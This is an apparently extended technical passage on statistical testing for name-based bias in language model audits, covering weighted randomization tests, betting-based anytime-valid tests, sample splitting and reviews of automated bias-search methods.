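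In Nair and Janson's general set-up, contexts come from outside and an algorithm chooses actions. An auditor who picks her own résumés can treat the template and the cue together as the action, and test whether the cue matters with the template held fixed. $L$ then includes the probability of picking the template, which was the middle factor that did not cancel in Ham and Qiu's test.

The proof imagines that someone shuffles the $B+1$ data sets and hides which one is real. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is $D_b$ is proportional to

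$$f(D_b) \prod_{k \ne b} r(D_k \mid D_b),$$

the chance that the audit produced $D_b$ times the chance of then redrawing all the others from it. Proportionality allows $L$ to replace $f$. If the redraws ignore the real cues, the product is a constant divided by $r(D_b)$, and the result is the weight $w_b$. (Nair and Janson keep the longer formula for redraws that depend on the real data, but it can take on the order of $B^2$ calculations instead of $B$.) The real statistic is therefore a random draw from the $B+1$ statistics with these weights, and the chance that it falls among top values with a total weight of at most $a$ is itself at most $a$.

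Nair and Janson also adapt Besag and Clifford's 1989 Markov chain method. The chain starts from the real data and proposes small changes, such as swapping the two names in one pair. It accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on how $L$ changes, and otherwise keeps the current data set. Likely data sets then appear more often, so the p-value needs no weights. Its validity depends on the same proportionality condition. In the paper's simulations, this version never had more power than the weighted test and often had less, especially with few redraws.

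### What happens to the auditor who switched

The auditor who switched to constant résumés as soon as her running p-value reached 0.05 followed a rule that involved no chance. In the weighted test, an order of the names therefore has positive weight only if it would have triggered the switch at the same pair. Only one order has positive weight if she switched after the fifth pair, and five do if she switched after the eighth.

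Each pair adds at most one lead, and the number needed for a switch never falls, so she cannot overshoot that number, and every remaining order has the same number of leads. With the number of leads as the statistic, every remaining order ties with the real data and $p = 1$. Another statistic would not help much, because with five equally weighted orders no p-value can be below 1/5. The evidence of bias was in how early she switched, and the test cannot use it because it holds the list of résumés fixed, including the moment of the switch.

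The test can still reject the null hypothesis if she never switches. With a budget of eight pairs, 248 of the 256 orders avoid an early switch, and five of those have seven leads for Emily. An audit with that result therefore has a p-value of 5/248, or 0.020. The table compares this test with an ordinary sign-flip test on eight variable pairs without switching.

| Chance that Emily leads in a pair | Rejections, no switching | Rejections, switching and weighted test |
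|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The false alarm rate is back below 5%. But the most biased model, one that always favours Emily, triggers the switch every time, so the test never detects it.

### Leaving some of the choice to chance

The auditor can recover power by making the selection rule random. Suppose the program looks at the results once, after eight variable pairs. It moves to constant résumés with probability 0.9 if Emily led in all eight, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If she did lead in all eight and the program moved on, the weighted p-value is

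$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 255 \times 0.1} \approx 0.034.$$

A rule that switched if and only if Emily had led in all eight would give $p = 1$, and a rule that ignored the names would give 1/256, or 0.004. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the p-value rises to 0.28. In general, if the chosen templates were at most nine times as likely under one order of the names as under another, the p-value is at most nine times what it would be without the dependence. These factors multiply, so three such decisions could raise the p-value by up to a factor of 729. An auditor who wants a program to react to the names should let it do so rarely or with only small changes in the probabilities.

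A coarse decision can also preserve power without added randomness. Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, consider trials with a few planned stages. Their example is a heart drug that seemed to work better in patients with a high genetic risk. A new trial might recruit patients at both high and low risk, then continue only with the group that responds better. Their test keeps only the redraws that would have led to the same selection.

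An audit program might run eight pairs of nursing résumés and add four more if Emily leads in at least six. Suppose she leads in seven of the first eight and all four added pairs. A test that ignores the selection gives $p = 13/4096$, or 0.003, which is too small. Discarding the first stage is valid but leaves only four pairs, so $p = 1/16$, or 0.063. Conditioning on the selection leaves 37 possible outcomes for the first stage and 16 for the second. Of these 592 combinations, 13 have eleven or more leads, so $p = 0.022$. The selection depended only on whether the count reached six, so the test can still use the remaining information from the first stage.

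### Power under deterministic rules

Nair and Janson found another source of power, which is available even when the program makes no random choices. It requires the distribution of outputs, given the prompt, to stay the same throughout the audit. Suppose the résumés arrive at random from a single population, and a program starts with Emily, keeps the same name after a score of 7 or more and otherwise switches to the other name, Lakisha. If the scores are 8, 3 and 9, the names are Emily, Emily and Lakisha. Rerunning the program on the same scores in the same order always gives the same names. But under these conditions, if names have no effect, the résumés and their scores could equally well have come in another order. In the order 3, 8, 9, the program would have used Emily, Lakisha and Lakisha. Shuffling the résumés with their scores before each rerun therefore produces different assignments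 to compare with the real one.

The paper tests this in simulations with 10 to 100 steps, 100 redraws per test and 1,000 trials per setting. The simulations break ties at random so that every test has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. One setting has two treatments, and under the alternative hypothesis one is better than the other by one standard deviation of the noise. Under an algorithm that usually takes the best-looking treatment but sometimes picks at random, shuffling had more power than the unweighted test that only reruns the algorithm. Under LinUCB, a deterministic algorithm that favours options with high or uncertain predicted outcomes, the shuffled test had high power, which grew with the number of steps, while the unweighted test rejected 5% of the time whether or not there was an effect. The weights in this setting are all equal, so all of the gain comes from shuffling.

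Another simulation is closer to an audit in which the auditor chooses templates. Each algorithm chooses among three options, and the simulation tests whether the first two have the same outcomes. In an audit, those two could be one résumé under two names, and the third a different résumé. Nair and Janson know of no earlier exact test for this problem. The false alarm rate was again 5%, and power was quite high, but lower than when the options were picked uniformly at random. The algorithms favored options with high outcomes, so they rarely tried the worse of the two being compared. An auditor would lose power the same way if her program favored high scores instead of large gaps between names.

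Shuffling does not help the auditor who switched after five pairs. Her program could only have produced lists that start with five variable résumés, all favouring Emily, so every shuffled data set has the same total. Shuffling also removes the protection against drift that the coin tosses provided. If the provider updates the model halfway through, a test that shuffles early and late prompts together can reject the null hypothesis even if names have no effect. Nair and Janson describe a related test for whether the outputs change over time, which an auditor could run as a check.

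### What the auditor has to record

Rosenberger stresses in *Randomization Tests* that a randomization test has to use the actual probabilities of the assignments. To compute them, an auditor needs to keep the version of the program that ran and everything it took as input, including any runs she later discarded. A log of the probability with which the program picked its template at each step isn't enough, because the weights also depend on the probabilities it would have used if the names had come out differently.

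The random seeds matter less, because the weights use the probabilities of the choices and not the particular random numbers used to make them. One of Nair and Janson's redrawing schemes for detecting drift does need those numbers. The seeds are also worth keeping because an outsider can use them to replay the audit and check that the program picked these prompts. If the auditor overrides the program even once because of how a name scored, $L$ contains a factor that nobody can calculate.

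A human investigator produces such factors all the time. She may remember why she tried a fourth nurse's résumé, but she can't give the probability that she would have tried it if Lakisha had scored higher on the first three. Any probability she wrote down afterwards would be a guess, so the p-value would be no more reliable than that guess.

If a language model picks the prompts and the auditor runs it herself, she can feed it each redrawn history and compute how likely it would be to choose the same templates. With 200 choices and 999 redraws, this takes about 200,000 evaluations. If the model reasons in text before choosing, she would also have to add up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same choice. If it writes new templates freely, a small change in the history can make the exact wording of the next template far less likely. The real data may then carry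 nearly all the weight, which pushes the p-value towards 1.

She can't compute these probabilities through an interface that returns only text. She could instead redraw the names, let the model choose again and keep only the redraws in which it picks the same templates. Freidling and colleagues use this technique, called rejection sampling, for experiments with a few stages, but it becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. If a model picks one of five résumés at random twenty times, the chance of repeating the whole list is about one in $10^{14}$. She also needs access to the same version of the model when she computes the p-value, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

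## When the auditor follows no written rule: testing by betting

In a betting test, the auditor bets play money on one coin toss at a time. Between bets, she may pick the next template for any reason, or stop. The test doesn't require knowing the probabilities of her choices.

In the paired design, a coin flip determines which name goes first. Suppose the auditor suspects that the model favours Emily. She starts with a wealth of 1, and before each pair she stakes half her wealth on Emily getting the higher score. The auditor's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if Emily scores higher and by 0.5 if Lakisha does, and a tie leaves it unchanged. She rejects the null hypothesis at level $a$ if her wealth ever reaches $1/a$, which is 20 for a 5% test.

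If names have no effect, both kinds of lead are equally likely. The average multiplier is then $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, so she can't expect to gain, whichever résumé she picks. Eight leads in a row for Emily bring her wealth to $1.5^8 = 25.6$, which is enough to reject, but seven out of eight bring it only to 8.5, which isn't. A sign-flip test on eight pairs fixed in advance would have rejected with seven leads, with a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035.

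### Ville's inequality

Write $S_t$ for the wealth after $t$ bets. In a fair game, the expected wealth after the next bet equals the present wealth, whatever has happened so far:

$$E[S_t \mid \text{everything before bet } t] = S_{t-1}.$$

For a fair game that starts at 1 and in which wealth never becomes negative, Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that

$$P(S_t \ge 1/a \text{ for some } t) \le a.$$

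To see why, suppose the auditor quits as soon as her wealth reaches $1/a$, or after $n$ bets if it never does. Her expected final wealth is still 1, because no quitting rule makes a fair game profitable. If she reached $1/a$ with probability greater than $a$, those cases alone would contribute more than $a \times 1/a = 1$ to that expected value, which is impossible. The probability is therefore at most $a$ for every $n$, so the bound holds even with no limit on the number of bets.

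Her wealth is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes for audits that search for failing subgroups.

### Betting with one name per template

In the single-run design, each template gets only one name, so there is no second score to compare. In their sequential version of the conditional randomization test, Shaer and colleagues solve this with a *dummy cue*, a second name that the auditor draws but never sends to the model.

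1. Draw the real cue for a template, run the prompt and record the output.
2. Draw a dummy cue from the same assignment distribution, without looking at the output.
3. Take a predictive model trained only on earlier prompts. Predict the output once from the template and the real cue, and once from the template and the dummy cue, and compute both squared errors.
4. Turn the errors into a betting score $W_t$ between $-1$ and 1. The score is positive if the real cue gave the better prediction and negative if the dummy did, and exchanging the two cues must reverse its sign.
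5. Multiply the wealth by $1 + vW_t$, where $v$ is the fraction staked.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth is at least $1/a$. Otherwise, add the new result to the training data and go on to the next prompt.

Suppose the predictive model forecasts a score of 7.2 for a nursing résumé with Emily's name and 6.1 with Lakisha's. The real name is Lakisha, the dummy is Emily and the actual score is 6. The squared errors are 0.01 for the real name and 1.44 for the dummy, so the auditor wins the bet.

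When two names are equally likely, the dummy matches the real name half the time, and those bets have no effect. Shaer and colleagues therefore suggest drawing several dummies and averaging their betting scores. In their simulations, this raised power by up to about 20 percentage points.

The game is fair because of a symmetry. Fix everything that happened before this prompt. The real and dummy cues are independent draws from the same distribution, and under the null hypothesis the output gives no information about either of them. Exchanging the two cues therefore leaves the joint distribution of cues, output and template unchanged. But the exchange also reverses the sign of $W_t$. So $W_t$ is as likely to take any positive value as the corresponding negative one, its mean is zero, and

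$$E[S_t \mid \text{past}] = S_{t-1}\,(1 + v\,E[W_t \mid \text{past}]) = S_{t-1}.$$

A poor predictive model costs the auditor power, but it can't make the game unfair.

### A parallel test without dummies

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, developed a similar test at about the same time. Theirs multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{h_t(X_t, Y_t, Z_t)}{\sum_x q_t(x)\, h_t(x, Y_t, Z_t)},$$

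where $q_t$ is the assignment distribution and $h_t$ is any positive function that the auditor fixes beforehand. A natural choice is her estimate of the probability of the output, given the cue and the template. Suppose she believes that the model approves 60% of candidates named Emily and 40% of those named Lakisha. With equal odds for the names, the denominator is 0.5 for either answer. An approval for Emily or a refusal for Lakisha multiplies her wealth by 1.2, and the other two results multiply it by 0.8.

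Under the null hypothesis, knowing the output doesn't change the odds of the names, so the numerator's average equals the denominator. If there are too many cues to sum over, the auditor can replace the denominator with an average over randomly drawn cues, but she has to include the real one. Leaving it out makes the test reject too often, just as omitting the added 1 from the p-value formula does.

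If $h_t$ is the true probability of the output, this test has the highest possible expected growth in the logarithm of wealth. In practice the auditor must estimate that probability. Shaer and colleagues compared the two tests on yes-or-no outcomes, using 100 simulated data sets per setting. The test by Grünwald and colleagues had more power when the effect was linear, and the dummy test had more when the effect depended on a complicated interaction with other variables.

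### Derivation: why the auditor may choose templates freely

Shaer and colleagues assume that every triple of cue, output and template is drawn independently from one distribution. An auditor who tries a fourth nursing résumé because Lakisha scored lower on the first three violates this assumption. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, removes the assumption by changing only what their proof conditions on.

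Let $H_{t-1}$ be everything that has happened before prompt $t$, including all earlier templates, names, outputs and bets, and whatever the auditor has read or thought. Using any of this, she chooses the template $Z_t$, the odds $q_t$, the stake $v_t$ and the predictive model. Only then does a fresh random draw with odds $q_t$ pick the cue. Given $H_{t-1}$ and all her choices:

1. The real cue and the dummy cue are independent draws from $q_t$, because the auditor's random number generator made them so.
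2. Under the null hypothesis, the output has the same distribution whichever cue the prompt contains, so it is independent of both cues.
3. Exchanging the cues therefore changes nothing except the sign of $W_t$, and $E[W_t \mid H_{t-1}, Z_t, q_t, v_t] = 0$.

This is true for every template she could have chosen, so the average over her choice is also zero, whatever the probabilities of the choices were. Therefore $E[S_t \mid H_{t-1}] = S_{t-1}$, and Ville's inequality applies. Unlike the weighted test, this test doesn't need the selection probability $s_t$. The same steps work for the paired design, where a fresh coin flip decides the order of the names.

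Grünwald and colleagues support this conclusion for their own test. They note that each new data point may depend on all the earlier ones, provided the denominator uses the odds that applied at the time. Their example is a clinical trial that assigns treatments based on earlier patients' responses.

Each bet is settled before the auditor picks the next template, so nobody has to rerun her decisions, or those of a language model that picks the prompts for her. The single-run version even allows outputs to depend on earlier prompts, because $H_{t-1}$ includes those prompts.

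The weighted test gave a p-value of 1 to the auditor who switched to constant résumés after five straight leads for Emily. With half-stake bets, her wealth is 7.6 at the switch and stays there, because constant résumés produce only ties. That isn't enough to reject, but she keeps the evidence. If she goes back to variable résumés and Emily leads three more times, her wealth reaches 25.6.

### What breaks the guarantee

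The auditor must fix the template, the odds and the stake before the draw, and afterwards she must count every result.

The test can wrongly indicate bias if the auditor rewrites the template after seeing the cue. Suppose the coin picks Lakisha and the auditor then shortens the résumé, which she wouldn't have done for Emily. If the model gives short résumés lower scores whatever the name, Lakisha's scores will be lower. A predictive model that doesn't account for length will learn to predict this, and the wealth will grow although the name has no effect.

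*Discarding runs.* Suppose the auditor drops one in five of the pairs in which Lakisha leads, because they look like glitches. Even if names have no effect, Emily leads in five of every nine remaining pairs, and a half-stake bet multiplies the wealth by 1.06 on average. The auditor may drop runs by a rule that ignores the names, such as leaving out every pair with a refusal. Abandoning an audit that is going badly and starting again with a new stake of 1 also discards runs. She has then staked 2 in total, so the two wealths together must reach 40.

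*Changing the bet after seeing the output.* Shaer and colleagues point out that anyone who can stake nothing on bets already lost and the full amount on bets already won will get rich whether or not the null hypothesis is true. Training the predictive model on the current output before placing the bet has a similar effect.

Suppose a faulty random number generator picks Emily 52% of the time but the test assumes 50%. Bets that favour Emily's name, whatever the score, would multiply wealth by 20 after about 3,700 prompts. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, describe existing sequential tests, including that of Shaer and colleagues, as fragile when analysts have to estimate the distribution of the cue. An error too small to matter in a short audit can become detectable as data accumulate. An auditor who draws the names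 herself avoids this problem as long as her generator works.

An outsider can't tell from the final data whether the auditor kept to this order. The auditor can let others check by logging each template and stake with a time stamp before a program draws the name.

### How much to stake

A half stake isn't always a good choice. If Emily leads in six pairs out of ten, the wealth falls to $1.5^6 \times 0.5^4 = 0.71$, even though she leads more often. In the long run, half-stake bets lose money unless Emily leads in more than about 63% of the untied pairs. Staking everything is worse, because although five leads in a row for Emily would multiply the wealth by 32, a single lead for Lakisha would reduce it to zero permanently.

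*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) works out the best stake for an audit that uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Some companies resell access to language models, and customers pay for answers that involve more reasoning. The auditor sends a reseller the same problem twice, asking once for the paid level of reasoning and once for a low level, in random order, and bets that the paid answer will be better. If the reseller secretly uses the low level for both requests, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

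Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs without a tie and $\theta$ the share of those pairs that the auditor wins. The best stake is a fraction $2\theta - 1$ of the current wealth, and the expected number of pairs is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/a)}{\rho\,[\theta \ln 2\theta + (1-\theta)\ln 2(1-\theta)]}.$$

With no ties and a 5% level, this gives about 16 pairs if Emily leads 80% of the time and about 149 if she leads 60%. In the large hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo answered differently on 5.8% of the pairs, and 68% of those favoured the White name. At these rates, an auditor who knew the best stake could reject the null hypothesis with about 750 pairs instead of 24,024, but 750 would be too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely.

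The auditor doesn't know $\theta$ in advance. Zhang and colleagues, like Shaer and colleagues, therefore spread the initial stake evenly over all fractions $f$ from 0 to 1 and add up the results. After $s$ wins in $d$ untied pairs, the wealth is

$$\int_0^1 (1+f)^s (1-f)^{d-s}\, df.$$

An average of fair games is also fair. With the average, seven leads in a row give 31.9, which is enough to reject, whereas half-stake bets need eight. Seven leads out of eight give 7.0, which is not enough. Money bet at the fractions that suit the data grows fastest and soon makes up most of the total, so the auditor needs only slightly more pairs than if she had known the best stake.

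Zhang and colleagues ran their audit on a reseller service they had built. The audit wrongly cleared 3.7% of the cases in which they had secretly lowered the reasoning level, which is within the 5% limit. A rejection shows only that the service treated the two requests differently, although they take it to mean that the customer got the level they paid for. So a reseller that cut the highest level to a medium one might still pass.

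### A p-value that is valid at any time

Wealth converts into a p-value through its highest point so far:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{\max(S_0, S_1, \dots, S_t)}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that $p_t$ is *ever* at or below $a$ is at most $a$ under the null hypothesis. The auditor may therefore check $p_t$ after every pair, stop when she likes the result, or resume an audit she had considered finished.

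This freedom makes the p-value larger. After eight straight leads with half-stake bets it is 0.039, while the sign-flip test for a fixed number of pairs gives 1/256, or 0.004. The p-value also depends on the order of the results. With seven leads out of eight, it is 0.117 if Lakisha's lead came first and 0.059 if it came last, because the wealth had already reached 17.1 by then.

The table compares the two tests for a budget of 20 pairs without ties. The sign-flip test needs all 20 pairs and rejects if Emily leads in at least 15. The betting test uses half-stake bets and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

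| Chance that Emily leads in a pair | Rejections, sign-flip test | Rejections, betting test | Average pairs used by the betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 19.9 |
| 70% | 42% | 35% | 17.7 |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 14.6 |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 10.9 |

The betting test misses some biases that the sign-flip test would find, but it often finishes sooner. Grünwald and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes. The betting test needed a larger maximum sample than the conditional randomization test to reach the same power, but because it could stop early, its average sample was no larger. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, the standard test had more power than the betting test in small samples and about the same power beyond 1,000 observations.

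If the budget runs out first, the auditor can recover some power with one last random draw. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if the final wealth is at least $U/a$. With a wealth of 8.5, this rejects 43% of the time, and the overall false alarm rate stays below 5%. But the verdict then depends partly on the draw, which has nothing to do with the model. The auditor can do this only once, so she should skip it if she might collect more data later.

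### Several attributes or kinds of template

An auditor who tests nurses, sales staff, teachers and drivers can keep a separate wealth for each occupation. To test whether names matter in any of them, she has to combine the four numbers. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare four ways of doing so. With $k$ streams of data, she can reject when

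- the highest wealth reaches $k/a$ (the Bonferroni correction),
- the average reaches $1/a$,
- the product reaches $1/a$, or
- the mean of the average and the product reaches $1/a$, which they call the balanced test.

Here are two invented audits at the 5% level, with the results that lead to a rejection in bold.

| Nursing | Sales | Teaching | Driving | Highest (needs 80) | Average (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) | Balanced (needs 20) |
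|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.3 | **48** | **25.6** |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **90** | **22.8** | 5.4 | 14.1 |

The product works best when most occupations show some evidence, and the average works best when a few show strong evidence. The average also rejects whenever the Bonferroni rule does, because the average is never smaller than the highest wealth divided by $k$. In simulations with 250 streams, the product test usually rejected within 50 steps when 75% of the streams had an effect, but it had not rejected after 1,000 steps when only 1% did. The balanced test came close to the faster method in both cases. The auditor must choose one of these rules before she sees the results.

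Bharti and colleagues assume independent draws from a fixed distribution within each stream. If the auditor draws the names with fresh coin flips, the derivation above makes this assumption unnecessary, and she may choose the next occupation based on all the earlier results. Each bet then multiplies one stream's wealth by a factor that averages 1, so the average and the product of the wealths both remain fair. The product is the wealth she would have if she had made all the bets with a single stake.

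When she varies race and gender in the same prompt, each with its own coin, she can bet on both attributes with one output. Unlike in the adaptive randomization test, the gender coin's odds may depend on the races in earlier prompts. To test the claim that neither attribute matters, she should average the two wealths. Multiplying them isn't valid in general, because the two bets share an output and may tend to win together. If she wants to name the attribute that made a difference, she can require a wealth of 40 for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

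### Betting tests of group fairness

Betting tests can also check whether a system's decisions differ on average between groups of real people. Chugg and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two groups have the same mean prediction. The groups might be all the male and all the female loan applicants, or only the men and women who would have repaid the loan. A name swap tests a different claim, because a lender's model that never uses gender can still approve more men if the male applicants have higher incomes.

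At each step, the test takes one prediction between 0 and 1 from each group and multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t(\hat Y_t^0 - \hat Y_t^1)$. An algorithm sets $\lambda_t$ from past data, and a negative value is a bet that the second group's prediction will be higher. The auditor can also test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ by splitting the stake between two games, one for each direction, and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the difference in each game.

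Nobody can assign a real applicant's gender at random, so the guarantee here depends on how the auditor samples people. In the simplest version, she draws them uniformly from each group. She may also use a sampling policy that changes with past results, but she must know the probability of selecting each kind of person and how common that kind is in the population, so that she can reweight the predictions. If she can only estimate how common each kind is, she needs a bound on the estimate's error. Choosing whom to test next on a hunch would invalidate this test, although it is harmless when a coin toss picks the name.

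Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Rerunning a permutation test after each new batch without a correction pushed the false alarm rate far above the stated level. Halving the significance level for each new batch fixed this when the data came from a stable source, but the corrected tests usually took longer than betting to detect unfair models.

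Bharti and colleagues extend this approach to many groups at once. In one experiment, they tested whether a medical image model's predictions were too high or too low on average in any of ten groups, such as chest X-rays and breast mammograms. They observe every group at each step and again assume that draws within each group are independent.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also test whether a group gap exceeds a tolerance, but they use a likelihood ratio instead of bets. Their auditor goes through a fixed pool of cases in random order and may find that the model complies, find that it violates the limit, or reach no conclusion. The stopping thresholds come from classical sequential testing, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe them as operational, with no exact guarantee on error rates. With a tolerance of 5 percentage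 points, the audit took about 200 cases on average to detect gaps of 17 points in approval-type decisions. For a gap of 7.5 points among people who should have received a positive decision, 16 of 20 runs ended without a conclusion.

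## Automated search for biased prompts, and testing on fresh data

An auditor can let a program choose the prompts, trying thousands and learning from each answer. She could place bets throughout the search, as in the previous section. The two systems below report scores or intervals instead, so she needs another way to tell a real bias from a chance result.

### Mutating questions until the answers differ

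*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate questions and favours those that score well. Every question contains a placeholder such as {male/female}, which a program fills in to make the counterfactual versions. In one question, a {male/female} co-founder wants an email proposing a fair equity split with two other founders. Grok-4 suggested 40% and final decision-making authority for the man, but an equal 33% each when the founder was a woman.

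For one attribute and one target model, the search goes as follows.

1. Start from seed questions sorted by subject area.
2. Divide a budget of 200 questions among the areas. Areas that have done well get 20% more and areas with few hits get 30% less. Part of the budget goes to new areas, which a language model invents.
3. Have the language model write questions on new topics (half of the budget), replace questions on existing topics (20%) and refine promising ones (30%).
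4. Put each question to the target model three times for every value of the attribute.
5. Have a judge model read all the answers to a question together and score them.
6. Save every question whose score passes a threshold. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, or until there are about 50 saved questions.

GPT-5-mini serves as both writer and judge. The score, called fitness, is

$$F = B \times \frac{6-R}{5} \times \frac{6-A}{5} \times \left(1 - \frac{U}{2}\right).$$

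$B$ is the strength of the bias, $R$ is how far the question itself calls for different answers, and $A$ is how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, each on a scale from 1 to 5. $U$ is 1 if the model refused to answer for some group and 0 otherwise. A question with $B=4$, $R=2$, $A=2$ and no refusal scores 2.56. With a refusal it would score 1.28, which is below the thresholds of 1.8 for race and religion and 1.4 for sex.

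Staab and colleagues ran the search on six smaller models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini. It went through 24,787 questions and produced 736 candidates for the benchmark. An automatic similarity check removed 42 of these, they checked the other 694 by hand, and the final benchmark has 407. Nine stronger models then answered the benchmark. On questions about sex, their average bias scores ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B. More than 65% of those questions drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. But each question had nine chances to do so, and wrong flags alone would produce about the same figure if the judge wrongly flagged each model's answers 11% of the time, independently.

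During development, random variation in the answers led the judge to label some questions as biased, so the search asks everything three times, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. GPT-4.1-mini showed little bias, so the search kept going to the last round. Twenty rounds of 200 questions make 4,000, and if 1% of them passed the threshold by luck, they would supply 40 of the 50 questions wanted. The nine evaluated models are not among the six that the search used, so this luck doesn't inflate their scores. It can inflate the scores if a developer runs the search on her own model and reads them off the saved questions.

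### Querying where two stand-in models disagree

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, also adapt their queries, but to estimate a fairness measure, the difference in AUC between two groups, with as few calls as possible. A group's AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one. The auditor has a large pool of texts with known labels and groups.

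The method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing, works like this.

1. Query the audited model on a small stratified sample.
2. Train two copies of BERT, a small language model, to reproduce all the scores so far within a tolerance. Subject to that, push one copy towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest.
3. Take the two gaps as the ends of an interval and the midpoint as the estimate. Stop if the interval is narrow enough.
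4. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two copies disagree most, and return to step 2.

The pools held about 50,000 texts each, and every figure below averages over 20 runs or their successive rounds.

| | News comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | Hate-speech classifier, deliberately biased | GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations |
| True gap | About 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.045 |
| Queries until the average error fell below 0.02 | 144 | 340 |
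| Same, with stratified random sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Intervals that contained the true gap | 95.4% | 33.3% |

The method saves many queries, though fewer when the auditor wants less precision. For an error of 0.05 on the biographies, it needed 148 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling.

The last row matters more for an auditor who wants a guarantee. The interval would be sure to contain the true gap if some version of BERT could match the audited model closely enough and the training found the true extremes. These conditions nearly held for the classifier, which is itself a relative of BERT, but not for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues therefore describe the interval as an operational proxy, without guaranteed coverage, when the conditions fail. The misses on the biographies averaged only 0.01, but the gap there may be as small as 0.02.

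They also argue that an interval is often more informative than a pass or fail, and that a regulator could declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. With interval coverage of 33%, nobody could state the error rate of that decision. Coin tosses can't supply a p-value here either, because the comments and biographies already belong to their groups and the auditor doesn't draw a cue at random.

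### Why the gap shrinks on a second run

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 résumés through a model whose scores don't depend on the applicant's name, each once as Emily and once as Lakisha. The two scores for a résumé differ only by noise, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. She keeps the ten résumés with the largest leads for Emily. Those leads average about 2.6 points in expectation. A sign-flip test on the ten gives $p = 1/1024$, because all ten favour Emily. If she runs the same ten résumés again, the expected average lead is zero.

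The gap also shrinks when there is real bias. A measured gap is the true gap plus luck, and a search for large gaps picks prompts on which both were high. Only the true gap carries over to the next run. Suppose the true gaps are also normally distributed across résumés, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. The table shows what happens to the ten largest leads out of 1,000.

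| Answers per name | Calls in the search | Average lead in the search | Expected lead when run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With one answer per name, the search overstates the bias on the selected résumés fivefold. With more answers per name, it picks prompts with larger true gaps and overstates those gaps less. With ten answers, it still overstates them by about 40%.

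### Searching first, then testing on fresh calls

The simplest valid fix is *sample splitting*. The auditor searches however she likes, then writes down the chosen prompts, the test statistic and the number of runs. She draws new cues by fresh coin tosses, makes new calls in separate conversations and computes the p-value from these alone. Because the prompts are fixed before the new cues are drawn, the proof for the standard test applies whether a person, a genetic algorithm or a language model did the searching.

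The p-value applies only to the ten résumés above. The null hypothesis is that, for each of them, the score has the same distribution whatever the name. A rejection is evidence that the name matters on at least one of the ten. To identify which ones, the auditor needs a p-value for each résumé and a correction for testing ten. The test doesn't measure how often the model treats ordinary users differently, because she chose these prompts for being unusual. A failure to reject also doesn't show that the name has no effect on the other 990.

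The test needs only 80 fresh calls, after a search of 2,000, if the true average lead is 0.6 points, as in the first row of the table. Four new pairs on each of the ten résumés would then detect the lead about nine times in ten. The auditor should not plan the test from the 3.0-point lead she saw in the search, though. If the true lead were 3.0, one new pair on each of five résumés would almost certainly be enough. With a true lead of 0.6, all five pairs would favour Emily only about one time in six, and fewer than five gives a p-value above 0.05.

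The auditor also has to account for every attempt. If the first test doesn't detect bias and she searches and tests again at the 5% level, the overall false alarm rate can approach 10%. She could allow 2.5% for each of two attempts, or use a betting test for the fresh calls.

### Reusing the search data

Splitting leaves the search data out of the p-value. The *selective randomization p-value* of Freidling and colleagues can use some of those data. It keeps only the redraws that would have led to the same selection. Whichever hypothesis the search picks, the false alarm rate given that pick is at most $a$.

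How much this recovers in a prompt search depends on what the auditor selected for. Suppose the auditor again selects the ten largest leads for Emily, then flips signs at random among all 1,000 differences. If one of the ten becomes a lead for Lakisha, it drops off the list, except in the extremely unlikely case that the other 990 résumés favour Lakisha even more. Almost every redraw that selects the same ten résumés therefore has all ten leads in Emily's favour, as in the real data. The search data contribute nothing, and the selective p-value is the same as with splitting.

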